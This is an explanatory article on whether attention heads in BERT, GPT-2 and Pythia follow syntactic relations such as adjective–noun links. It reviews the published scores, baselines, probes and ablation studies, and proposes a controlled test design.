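
1. Merge word pieces. BERT splits about 8% of the words in this text into several tokens, but the treebank links whole words. The weight to a split word is the sum of the weights to its pieces, and the weight from a split word is the mean of the weights from its pieces.
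2. For each word, take the other word that receives the most attention. The method leaves out the special tokens that BERT adds at the start of its input and after each text.
3. Count how often the treebank links those two words by a given relation. Each relation has two scores, one for dependents attending to governors and one for governors attending to dependents.
4. Do this for all 144 heads and keep the best one for each relation.
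5. Compare that head with a positional baseline, which uses the fixed distance that works best for the relation.

Merging word pieces can change whether a head's prediction counts as correct. Suppose BERT splits "fluffy" into two pieces, and a head's attention from "blue" is 0.15 and 0.20 to those pieces and 0.30 to "creature". Before merging, the largest weight is on "creature", the true governor. Adding the pieces' weights gives "fluffy" 0.35, so the prediction counts as wrong.

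The count covers only pairs that the treebank marks, so the adjective score excludes the predicate "old" in "the man was old". A high score means that a head attends correctly for most of the modifiers, but the same head may attend in the same way where there is no modifier.

### The scores for adjectives

Three other studies scored adjectives in a similar way. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian and examined the 48 heads of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They used an automatic parser to identify dependency relations, so the scores include some of its mistakes. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and ignored the direction of attention. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in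 *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, used BERT-base, but chose the heads on one set of sentences and tested them on another, which came from the treebank that Htut and colleagues used.

| Study | Model | Attention from | Best head (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Voita and colleagues | translation, WMT text | adjective | 82 | 72 |
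| | | noun | 74 | 72 |
| | translation, subtitles | adjective | 81 | 80 |
| | | noun | 81 | 80 |
| Htut and colleagues | BERT-large | either | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues | BERT-base | adjective | 90.6 | 78.3 |
| | | noun | 77.5 | 78.3 |

WMT is a standard collection of translated text. The last column gives the baseline, a rule that always picks the next word, which finds the noun for 68% to 80% of adjectives. Voita and colleagues call a head "syntactic" only if it beats the baseline by at least 10%, and only one of their four adjective results qualifies, at 82% against a baseline of 72%. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more data, reached 79.3% in the tests by Htut and colleagues, 0.6 points above the baseline. A BERT with random weights scored 11.1%, so the heads' accuracy comes from training, but training could have raised the score to nearly 79% just by producing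 a head that always attends to the next word.

The two results for BERT-base differ by 15 points, which may be partly because the texts differ. The baseline is ten points lower on the Wall Street Journal, so adjectives there are separated from their nouns more often, perhaps because financial news contains many phrases like "small business loan". The annotation schemes also differ.

### The adjective attends to the noun

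In BERT's best attention head for adjectives, the adjective attends to its noun, which is the reverse of the textbook picture. Dependents likewise attend to their governors for every relation in the table that Clark and colleagues published, except objects of prepositions, where the governor attends to the dependent. They suggest this is because a dependent has exactly one governor, while a governor may have several dependents.

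Because the measure counts only the largest attention weight from each word, it understates a head that spreads a noun's attention over several adjectives. In "a fluffy blue creature", both adjectives can put their largest weight on "creature", and a head that does this scores two out of two. But the noun has only one largest weight. If it gives 0.46 to "fluffy" and 0.45 to "blue", the head scores one out of two, even though it has done exactly what the textbook describes. We can't tell from the published figures how much this lowers the scores for attention from nouns.

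Only the noun-to-adjective scores measure the direction in the example. Two of them beat the baseline, by 2 points and 1 point, and the third falls 0.8 points below it. All the models in the table are bidirectional, so their adjectives could attend to the nouns instead. Adjectives in a left-to-right model mostly can't do this, so such a model may have learned better noun-to-adjective heads.

### How much a head does beyond the usual position

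The gap between a head and its baseline gives a lower limit on what the head does when the two words are not at the usual distance. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the head and $B$ that of the baseline. A share $B$ of all pairs stand at the baseline's distance, so at most $B$ of the head's successes can lie there. At least $A - B$ must lie among the remaining $1 - B$:

$$\text{accuracy at other distances} \;\geq\; \frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

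For every 1,000 adjectives in the Wall Street Journal, the noun is the next word in 683 cases, and the attention head finds the right noun in 756. Even if it got all 683 easy cases right, it must have found at least 73 of the other 317, or 23%. The same calculation gives a wide range of results for other relations that Clark and colleagues scored in BERT-base. They number heads by layer and then by position, so 4-10 is the tenth head of the fourth layer.

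| Dependent → governor | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | At other distances, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner → noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| direct object → verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| passive auxiliary → verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| auxiliary → verb | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 34 |
| adjective → noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
| noun in a compound → main noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |

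No fixed-distance rule can explain the determiner and object heads. The adjective figure is far weaker, but it is a minimum. Head 4-10 could in principle be right about every separated adjective if it got 36% of the adjacent ones wrong. With the scores from Limisiewicz and colleagues, the minimum rises to 57%, which rules out a pure next-word rule for their head. For the translation models, the minimum is 36% on WMT text and 5% on subtitles when the adjective attends.

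The bound excludes only fixed-distance rules. A head that attends from "the" to the next noun succeeds on "the dog", "the big dog" and "the big old dog", but fails on "the dog food", where the governor is "food". Such a head would easily beat every fixed distance, though it would only need to know which words are nouns. "The nearest earlier verb" would do much the same for objects, and "the next noun" for adjectives. All four studies compare heads only with fixed distances, and I expect the next-noun rule to come close to 94% for determiners. A high minimum therefore doesn't show whether a head follows the grammar or a simpler rule that usually gives the same result. Only the minority of sentences where the two give different results can distinguish them.

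### One head, several relations

Head 4-10 is the best head for adjectives, but whatever rule it follows isn't specific to them, because it is also the best head for noun compounds, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. It does no better than the next-word rule on compounds, but much better on passive auxiliaries, as in "was recently sold", where it has to skip a word to get from "was" to "sold". Clark and colleagues count five heads that put more than half of their attention on the next word, and 4-10 isn't one of them.

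Limisiewicz and colleagues found the same overlap in a BERT trained on many languages. In every language they tried except Japanese, some individual heads linked adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners to their governors. These heads tended to find the main word of a phrase, regardless of part of speech. "Attend to the main word of your phrase" describes them better than "attend to the noun you modify", although both rules pick the same word for an adjective in a noun phrase.

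French offers some evidence against a purely positional explanation. Most French adjectives follow their nouns, while English, German and Czech adjectives usually precede them. One head of the multilingual model finds the nouns of French adjectives and, to some extent, those of adjectives in the other three languages, which it could not do by always attending to the next noun. The evidence is limited because some of it comes from example sentences, and because a few very common French adjectives, such as "petit" and "grand", precede the noun. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out these exceptions, which may be why French shares any heads with the other languages.

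### Choosing the best of many heads

Choosing the best scorer among 144 heads, each tested in two directions, inflates the winning score because some heads do well by chance. The effect is small for common relations. In a sample of 2,500 adjectives, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the best of 288 equally good candidates would gain about 2.5 points by luck. The 7.3-point margin for adjectives in BERT-base is too large to come from this effect, but the 0.2-point margin for noun compounds could easily be chance.

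Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by testing heads on sentences they had not used to choose them. Their adjective head still beat the baseline by 12 points. For relations within a clause, ten annotated sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the baseline on average. The adjective result therefore has greater weaknesses than the choice of head.

### The attention that the method leaves out

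Leaving out the special tokens discards over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, because that much goes to the separator, the token that marks the end of each text. Clark and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The separator occurs twice in each passage, so an even spread of attention would give it about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues argued that the separator probably does not collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read, since more than 90% of its own attention goes to the two separators. The pattern in head 8-10 suggested instead that words attend to the separator when a head's function does not apply to them. In that head, objects attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer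 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, this gradient is very small for the separator. In the notation of the previous section, $g_i \cdot v_j$ is close to zero when $j$ is a separator, so attending to it has little effect on the prediction.

This makes the separator an early example of an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports equally small contributions from sink tokens in image models and in the left-to-right models LLaMA and OLMo. It also notes that the explanation so far reveals little about how sinks form during training or why some form at positions other than the first.

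A head can score well while giving almost no attention to the correct word. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of the attention from "old" to the separator, 0.02 to "man" and 0.01 to each of three other words. The scoring excludes the separator, so "man" ranks first and the head scores the same as one that gave "man" 0.95. Clark and colleagues checked this and found that including the special tokens barely changes the accuracy of most heads. When their best heads identify a governor correctly, the governor usually receives more attention than the separator too.

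The same check may give different results in newer models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token in a typical prompt. They argue that this concentration of attention, called an attention sink, is useful because it keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. On this view, a head that mostly attends to the first token is working normally, and its largest remaining weight often reflects no relation.

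### When the annotation and the head disagree

A treebank records linguists' decisions about how to parse sentences, and they could have decided differently. In "the old man's hat", the annotation that Clark and colleagues used makes "man" the dependent of "hat". BERT's best head for possessives, 7-6, treats the "'s" as the dependent instead. Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, so the head's score of 80.5%, against a baseline of 47.7%, includes such cases.

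Limisiewicz and colleagues went further and changed three annotation conventions to suit BERT. For example, the usual scheme for their data makes "animal" the main word of "cat is an animal", but BERT's attention fits better if the main word is "is". With the changes, accuracy for attention from verbs to subjects, averaged over several heads, rose from 70.1% to 76.0%. Changing the conventions is a reasonable way to study what structure the heads follow. It is circular as a test of whether they follow a given grammar, because the researchers had looked at the attention before making the changes. The adjective scores don't have this problem, since they are the same under both sets of conventions.

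### What the heads hold together

Single attention heads parse whole sentences poorly. When Clark and colleagues scored each head on all relations at once, the best found 34.5% of governors, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete trees from single heads, which were only slightly more accurate than such a rule overall and no more accurate for adjectives. In *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021), the best head scored 39.47 overall at dividing sentences into nested phrases, against 39.46 for a rule that always branches to the right. The advantage was larger for noun phrases, where the best head found 46% and the rule found 25%.

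The obvious reply is that a model with 144 heads has no need to put its grammar in one. Clark and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that they trained on parsed sentences while leaving BERT unchanged. For each word $j$, the probe gives every other word $i$ a probability of being its governor:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

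Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$. Training sets only $w_k$ and $u_k$, which determine how much head $k$ counts in each direction. In a second version, how much a head counts also depends on the two words, so the probe can give more weight to head 8-11 when one of them is "the". This version represents words by GloVe vectors, which come from an older method and do not depend on context.

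| What the classifier uses | Governors found (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single head, no training | 34.5 |
| Attention from all heads | 61 |
| Attention from all heads and word vectors | 77 |
| Word vectors and distance, no attention | 58 |
| Attention from a BERT with mostly random weights, and word vectors | 30 |

The 77% score is evidence that the heads jointly hold much more syntax than any of them does alone. The low score with random weights shows that the probe could not have learned to parse from the word vectors and meaningless attention. But a classifier that never sees BERT's attention already reaches 58%, so a fair estimate of what attention adds is closer to 19 points than to 77. The probe also learned from a treebank how to combine the heads, and BERT may not combine them in a similar way.

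Limisiewicz and colleagues needed less supervision because they used the annotation only to choose attention heads. They averaged up to four heads for each relation and direction and assembled the results into trees. This method found 52.0% of governors, compared with 37.4% with one head per relation and direction.

For adjectives, the extra heads cover different distances. One head links an adjective to its noun if they are at most two positions apart, and another does so at longer distances, as with "stable" in "a stable, green economy". The previous section led us to expect this division. The first head is probably head 4-10 again, since Limisiewicz and colleagues call it head 9 of layer 3, which is the same head if they count from zero. Averaging heads raised accuracy from 90.6% to 93.8%, and the minimum for separated pairs from 57% to 71%.

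### Syntax in the residual stream

Recent work looks for syntax mostly in the residual stream, where it can use the same test on models that read in different directions. The usual tool is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It learns one matrix $M$ such that

$$\lVert M (x_i - x_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the parse tree}$$

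In "a fluffy blue creature", "fluffy" should be at distance 1 from "creature" and distance 2 from "blue", although "blue" is closer in the sentence. Joining the words with the smallest distances between them then gives a tree without labels or directions.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained such probes on five models. At the best layer, the probe recovered 81.5% of links from BERT-base, 77.6% from GPT-2 and 78.3% from GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters. Reading in only one direction lowers recovery slightly. A probe recovered at most 9.3% of links from a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so the trees depend on what a model learned from word order.

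Vigneaux and colleagues also scored each relation separately. Adjectival modifiers scored in the upper part of the middle range. The typical distance between the two words and the variety of the governors explained most of the differences between relations in BERT. In their regression, doubling the distance lowers the predicted recovery rate by about 17 points. Each additional bit of entropy in the governors, a measure of variety that counts similar words as partly the same, lowers it by about 8 points. The results of a probe for a fully abstract relation should not depend much on which nouns and verbs are involved.

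The distance between words can also make a probe less accurate. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on specially constructed sentences. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The probes still did far better than the models' raw vectors or a rule based on distance. Some of the bias may come from the probe rather than the model, because most links in its training sentences join neighbouring words.

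This matters less in practice for adjectives, but a good score on them is also less informative. About 90% of adjectival modifiers in the Wall Street Journal are within two words of their noun, where probes work best for any relation. Vigneaux and colleagues add that nobody has yet proven models use the structure their probes detect.

### Left-to-right models

We cannot infer from a representation of the relation in the residual stream which heads, if any, attend along it. There seems to be no published table of heads by relation for current left-to-right models that could be compared with the BERT results. The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) includes adjectival modifiers among the relations that have specialised heads, but most of the studies it cites for such heads date from 2018 and 2019.

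Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted the method to GPT-2 and to Pythia, a family of open left-to-right models. They built on *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which had used it to follow BERT during training. Because each pair of words in these left-to-right models has only one attention weight, they take the largest weight to or from each word. For "blue" in "a fluffy blue creature", they compare the weight from "blue" to "fluffy" with the weight from "creature" to "blue".

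This version suits adjectives better than the original, because "fluffy" and "blue" can both be matched with "creature". But it compares weights from different words, and a word late in a long text divides its attention among more tokens than an early one. Aoyama and Wilcox tried correcting for this and got similar results. Their published score averages all relations, weighted by how common each is, so a model could score well because of determiners and objects even if its heads didn't favor the link between adjectives and their nouns.

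## Test sentences that separate grammar from position and word choice

Test sentences can separate the grammatical rule from simpler rules that usually give the same result in ordinary text. One method keeps the grammatical relation and changes the distance, as in "a blue hat" and "a blue wool hat". If "hat" attends to "blue" in both, the head is not using a fixed position. Another method keeps the words and their distance but changes the relation, as in "the old wool hat" and "the old man's hat". If "hat" attends to "old" equally in both, the head is not following the relation. Unusual word pairs, such as "a hungry hat", show how much the head depends on familiar combinations.

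### Distractor nouns in BERT

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, applied this idea to subjects and reflexive pronouns in BERT-base, with 10,000 generated sentences per pattern. In "the cat near the dog does sleep", the verb "does" agrees with "cat", while "dog" is a distractor right next to the verb. Their confusion score measures how the verb's attention divides between the two nouns:

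$$-\log_2 \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{distractor}}}$$

Here $a$ is the attention weight averaged over all heads in a layer. A score of 0 means the subject gets all the weight, and 1 means the weight is split evenly. The last column below shows each average score converted back into a share.

| Sentence | Confusion score | Subject's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51 |
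| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52 |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55 |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57 |

The relative clause ("that can comfort the dog") puts the subject two words farther from the verb and leaves the distractor where it was. The subject's share rises slightly, although it should fall if only distance mattered.

The evidence that attention follows grammar was weaker for reflexives. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" cannot refer to the prince, because "prince" is inside the relative clause. A distractor in that position should add no confusion, but it added 0.57 to the score, almost as much as the 0.60 from a noun that "himself" could grammatically refer to. When the distractor was female, the two figures fell to 0.49 and 0.50. The attention therefore depended more on gender,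 which a noun carries by itself, than on the structure of the sentence. Structural probes have a similar weakness. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes make more errors when the noun before the verb matches the subject in number.

Averaging over heads hides any specialized head. If one of the 12 heads in a layer directed all of its attention on the two nouns to the subject, and the other 11 split theirs evenly between the nouns, the layer would still score 0.88. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against specialization in single heads.

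### Two heads that look alike until the modifier moves

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) is the closest published test of the adjective–noun claim. It examines how Pythia models use a modifier to settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun. For example, "lamb" means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb." The sentences come from an existing dataset in which each noun appears in four sentences, two for each meaning, that differ only in the word before the noun. This gives six pairs of sentences per noun and 504 pairs in all. People had rated how related the noun's meanings are in each pair, from 1 to 5.

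To measure how well a model separates the meanings, Rivière and Trott computed the cosine distance between the noun's vectors in the two sentences of each pair. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that these distances account for. The 14-million-parameter model reached 0.15, the 410-million-parameter model 0.524, and the best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, 0.598. Agreement between people was 0.64.

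Two of the smallest model's 24 heads, (3,1) and (3,2), stood out. Both are in the third of six layers. Their attention from the noun to the modifier rose during training at about the same time as $R^2$, with the sharpest changes around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. By step 2,000, the model was close to its final $R^2$. At the end of training, (3,2) gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76.

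The modifier is the previous word in all these sentences, so Rivière and Trott first checked whether the heads were simply attending to the previous word. They took each head's attention to the modifier and subtracted its average attention from any token to the one before it. Both heads attended to the modifier significantly more than this average at some point in training, and (3,2) still did at the end of training. By this measure, (3,2) was the better candidate for a modifier head.

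They then separated the modifier from the noun in 310 sentences by inserting a nearly meaningless phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of", the word directly before the noun, while (3,1) still attended to "friendly". So (3,2) had passed the subtraction test without being a modifier head. A previous-word head that attends more sharply from nouns than from other words would also pass, because the average covers every word in the sentence.

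The result for (3,1) rules out a previous-word rule, but it doesn't show that the head follows the grammatical rule. In a standard parse of "friendly sort of lamb", "friendly" modifies "sort", not "lamb", so a head that strictly followed the adjectival modifier relation would attend to "friendly" from "sort". Head (3,1) may instead attend to the nearest earlier descriptive word, which requires less grammar and is still useful for distinguishing a pet lamb from lamb as food.

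A third test changed the part of speech of the helpful word. In 360 new sentences, a verb settled the meaning of a noun ("He swung the bat") or a noun settled the meaning of a verb ("The pond was drained"). In the small model, the heads that attended to the helpful verbs were almost entirely different from those that attended to the helpful nouns. Both groups were mostly in the last layer, and neither overlapped much with the original two heads. Rivière and Trott consider this a limitation because they were looking for heads that resolve ambiguity in general. But a head for adjectival modifiers should ignore verbs and subjects, so this result slightly supports the adjective–noun claim about (3,1).

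### The larger model

The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads, and several passed more than one test. Eleven attended to the modifier significantly more than to previous words in general. Heads (1,7) and (1,14) still attended to it when "sort of" came between, and they also attended to the helpful word when it was a verb or a noun. Rivière and Trott combined the tests, together with how closely each head's attention followed $R^2$ during training, into one index, on which head (1,14) ranked first. They cautiously suggest that a larger model has room for heads with a more abstract function.

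Three of the six top heads, (1,14), (1,3) and (1,13), are in the first layer, where a head cannot tell which noun an adjective modifies. A simpler explanation is that these heads give high scores to words with specific meanings and low scores to common ones like "sort" and "of", which would be enough to pass all three tests. Indifference to part of speech also suggests that a head attends to informative words of any kind. The later heads in the top six, such as (4,7) and (6,10), could use grammatical information from earlier layers, but these tests do not show that they do.

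### Ablating the query and key matrices

Rivière and Trott also tested whether the small model needs its two heads. They changed the query and key matrices but not the value and output matrices. In one version they set both matrices to zero, so that queries and keys no longer depended on the words. In the other they restored the values both matrices had after the first training step. The other two heads in the same layer served as controls. They repeated this at every saved checkpoint, ablating the heads singly and in pairs.

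| Model | Ablation | Extra loss of $R^2$ compared with controls | Extra loss as a share of the intact $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | set to zero | 0.03 | 21 points |
| 14M | reset to step 1 | 0.05 | 33 points |
| 410M | set to zero | 0.001 | 0.7 points |
| 410M | reset to step 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 points |

These figures are averages over training. Those for the small model come from its third layer, which contains the two heads and separates meanings best. In the larger model, Rivière and Trott ablated the six heads that scored highest on the index. The effect was tiny, appeared mostly in the first half of the model, and was gone by the last layer. Other heads may do the same job, as earlier work on redundancy suggests.

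In the small model, ablating (3,1) did the most harm early in training, and ablating (3,2) did the most harm later. The model came to rely more on the previous-word head than on the one that could find a modifier farther away. This fits the earlier argument that a previous-word head gets most of the reward in training. But Rivière and Trott measured the damage only on the original sentences, where the modifier is always adjacent, because they had no human ratings for the "sort of" versions. Head (3,1) could matter much more in those versions.

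They repeated the first part of the study on nine more training runs of the small model, which differed only in their random starting point. Attention to the modifier rose between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not repeat the "sort of" test on these runs, so the division between a previous-word head and a more flexible one could be specific to one model.

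### Grammar or plausible word pairs

A head's attention can also depend on word meanings. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, examined head 8.3 of GPT-2 small, which often seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. They wrote 84 pairs of test items from nine verbs and their typical objects. The head should attend from "eating" to "pork" in "I see the pork. I am eating", but not from "drinking" to "pork" in "I see the pork. I am drinking". The average attention weight was about 35% for likely objects and 5% for unlikely ones.

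Position can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both versions. Grammar can't explain it either, because "pork" is the object of "see" and no dependency relation crosses the full stop. The head responds to the fact that people eat pork and don't drink it. Merullo and colleagues similarly describe it as attending to relevant continuations of the text, and do not call it an object head. If someone had tested it only on sentences like "I am eating the pork", with attention from later words back to the verb, they could easily have mistaken this response for a grammatical relation.

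An earlier study had tested the same head within single sentences. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, used sentences from a reading experiment on people, which vary two nouns independently:

- the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered
- the plate that the butler with the tie accidentally shattered
- the letter that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered
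- the letter that the butler with the tie accidentally shattered

"Plate" or "letter" is the object of "shattered", and "cup" or "tie" is a distractor. For each head, Ryu counted how often the verb gave more attention to the breakable noun than to the unbreakable one in the same position. In head 8.3, the breakable noun got more attention over 70% of the time, both as an object and as a distractor. Ryu lists 19 heads with this result, including 8.3, though the text gives the total as 18. Two of them reached 95%. A head that follows only the object relation would not be expected to give more attention to "cup" than to "tie".

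A head's score on such a test is also a poor predictor of its importance. When Ryu removed the heads one at a time, removing head (0,10) caused the largest drop in the model's sensitivity to plausible objects, though this head was not among the best at picking the plausible noun. Removing it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so its contribution was probably general.

The same danger is greater for adjectives, because many adjectives and nouns, such as "blue" and "sky" or "old" and "man", occur together so often that a head could link them by vocabulary alone. The capacity argument in the theory section is a reason to expect many such heads.

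### Tests on larger and newer models

Instead of examining attention weights, recent studies swap a head's output between two sentences and measure how the model's prediction changes. They cover verbs and questions, not adjectives, but some control for position better than the older work.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are". They also varied the number of the nearer noun, so a model that copied it would fail. Pythia-1B chose the right verb form in 99% of the pairs after 2,000 training steps. The heads that carried the subject's number to the verb kept changing during training. Two heads did this early on, and a different one did it at the end. That last head, together with 18 neurons, accounted for most of the effect. It also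 worked with relative clauses, with nothing between subject and verb, and in sentences from Wikipedia, so it does not depend on a fixed distance.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compares sentences that have different relations over similar distances. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there because "who" is already the object of "liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object. In Pythia-1B, three heads in the middle layers carried this information in seven different constructions, including "It was the man that the boss scared", which has no question word. Control sentences that link a capital city to its country over a similar distance showed a different pattern. Strengthening the three heads also improved the model's verb agreement across distractors, so they probably serve more than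 one relation.

Other designs leave position uncontrolled. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared verb agreement in 29 languages and found that many of the same heads matter in languages that inflect their verbs. Its prompts follow one template in which the pronoun comes directly before the verb, so the attention patterns can't distinguish a head that attends to the subject from one that attends a short way back. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes heads that attend from verbs to subjects such as "Alice", but warns that they may simply attend to the first token or to a proper noun.

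### A design for testing an adjective–noun head

No published study seems to have tested a noun-to-adjective head with all of these controls. The design below would do so in a left-to-right model. It shows which adjective the last word of each phrase should attend to under each of three rules.

| Phrase | Nearest earlier adjective | Best-fitting adjective | True modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the old wool ski hat | old | old | old |
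| She saw the old man's hat | old | old | none |
| The man was old and the hat | old | old | none |
| the hungry giant's woollen ski hat | woollen | woollen | woollen |
| the woollen giant's hungry ski hat | hungry | woollen | hungry |
| the expensive small student loan | small | either | both |
| the expensive small business loan | small | either | expensive |

None of the phrases has an adjective directly before the last noun, so a head that attends to the previous word fails on all of them. In the first three phrases, "old" is the fourth token and "hat" is the seventh, if "man" and "'s" count as separate tokens. The two words and the distance between them are therefore the same in all three, and only the grammatical relation changes.

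The test would need a few hundred versions of each phrase, using words that the model's tokenizer does not split. The researcher should first choose candidate heads using ordinary parsed text, so that the test sentences don't affect the choice. A good measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the attention weight on the adjective and the weight on a start marker placed before every phrase. This equals the difference between their attention scores before the softmax, so it does not depend on how much attention the other words receive.

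If the measure is the same in the first three phrases, the head matches a pair of words at a certain distance, regardless of grammar. Every first-layer head must give this result, so this checks that the measurements are correct. If the measure is high in the first phrase and low in the next two, the head responds to something in the context, but that could still be a shortcut, such as ignoring adjectives that come before a possessive or an article.

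The two loan phrases test for that shortcut, because neither has anything of that kind between "small" and "loan". "Small" describes the loan in the "student" phrase but the business in the "business" phrase. A head that follows the relation should give "small" much less attention in the "business" phrase and keep attending to "expensive". Some of these phrases are ambiguous, so human readers should confirm the intended meaning. The giant phrases test whether a head relies on plausibility. A head like 8.3 would attend to "woollen" in both, even when the giant is made of wool.

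A head that passes all these tests may still not be specific to adjectives. Phrases such as "the wool hat" and "my hat" would show whether it attends to any word that depends on the noun, as BERT's head 4-10 seems to do in the other direction. The tests should also cover several training runs, since the position of such heads, and perhaps how functions are divided among them, can change with the random initialization.

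Finally, the model has to distinguish the phrases. After "She saw the old man's hat. The one that was old was the", it should give "man" a higher probability than "hat". If the first sentence is instead "She saw the man's old hat", it should give "hat" the higher probability. If the model can't do this, we would expect its heads to fail too. If it can but no head passes, it must track the relation in some other way.

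## What a single head does across ordinary text

Test sentences show only how a head treats the words they contain. We could add a second function to the hand-made head from the first section without changing how it treats noun phrases. Suppose we give its queries and keys a third entry, with the query (0, 0, 4) for the token "776" and the key (0, 0, 1) for the token "1". If the tokenizer splits "1776" into these two tokens, "776" now attends to "1". The third entry is zero for every token in "a fluffy blue creature", so it doesn't change any dot product there. A researcher who tested only noun phrases would still call this an adjective head.

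Researchers call a head that does several unrelated jobs polysemantic. To look for such jobs, they run a model on a large sample of ordinary text and examine the places where the head attends most strongly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this and uses it on heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Two of these heads already had labels from earlier studies of a single task, but neither label covered what the head does in ordinary text.

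### One head with three jobs

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They called one early-layer head a "line width head". It attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the line is.

Luger and colleagues found that the head does two more jobs in ordinary text. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the last three digits, so in "1776" the head attends from "776" back to "1". The head also connects the pieces of long words, such as by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three jobs accounted for most of the examples the team looked at.

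Tokens that look different to a reader can have similar queries and keys, so the head might have been doing one job that only looked like three. To check, the team plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs separately, each along the few directions in which it varies most. The three jobs formed separate groups in all three plots. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because an obvious difference in a plot may have no effect on the attention score. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head.

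When the team tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This limit was unexpected, because the attention patterns and an analysis of which features in the two tokens raise the score had both suggested that the head joins all years from 1000 to 1999. Examples in which nouns attend to their adjectives could hide a similar gap, such as a group of adjectives that the head ignores. Finding it would take the same kind of test, with many adjectives tried in one fixed sentence.

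A head can do several jobs and write the result of each in a different direction of the residual stream, so later layers can distinguish the results. A single neuron can't do this because it always writes in the same direction. A head could therefore link adjectives to nouns well even if it also joins the pieces of years.

A head can also have a preferred target and a fallback. The hand-made head attends to an adjective if there is one and otherwise to the article. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often trained heads work this way, but they analysed one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal competition between tokens. Testing only phrases that contain an adjective would also miss the fallback.

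### How many heads do several jobs

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how many heads do more than one job, based on a survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The team trained one on the output of each attention layer. For every head, they took the ten features it contributed to most and inspected the texts in which those features were active. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130, about 90%, seemed to do at least two different jobs.

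They checked one of these cases without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both repeats digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. They wrote artificial texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

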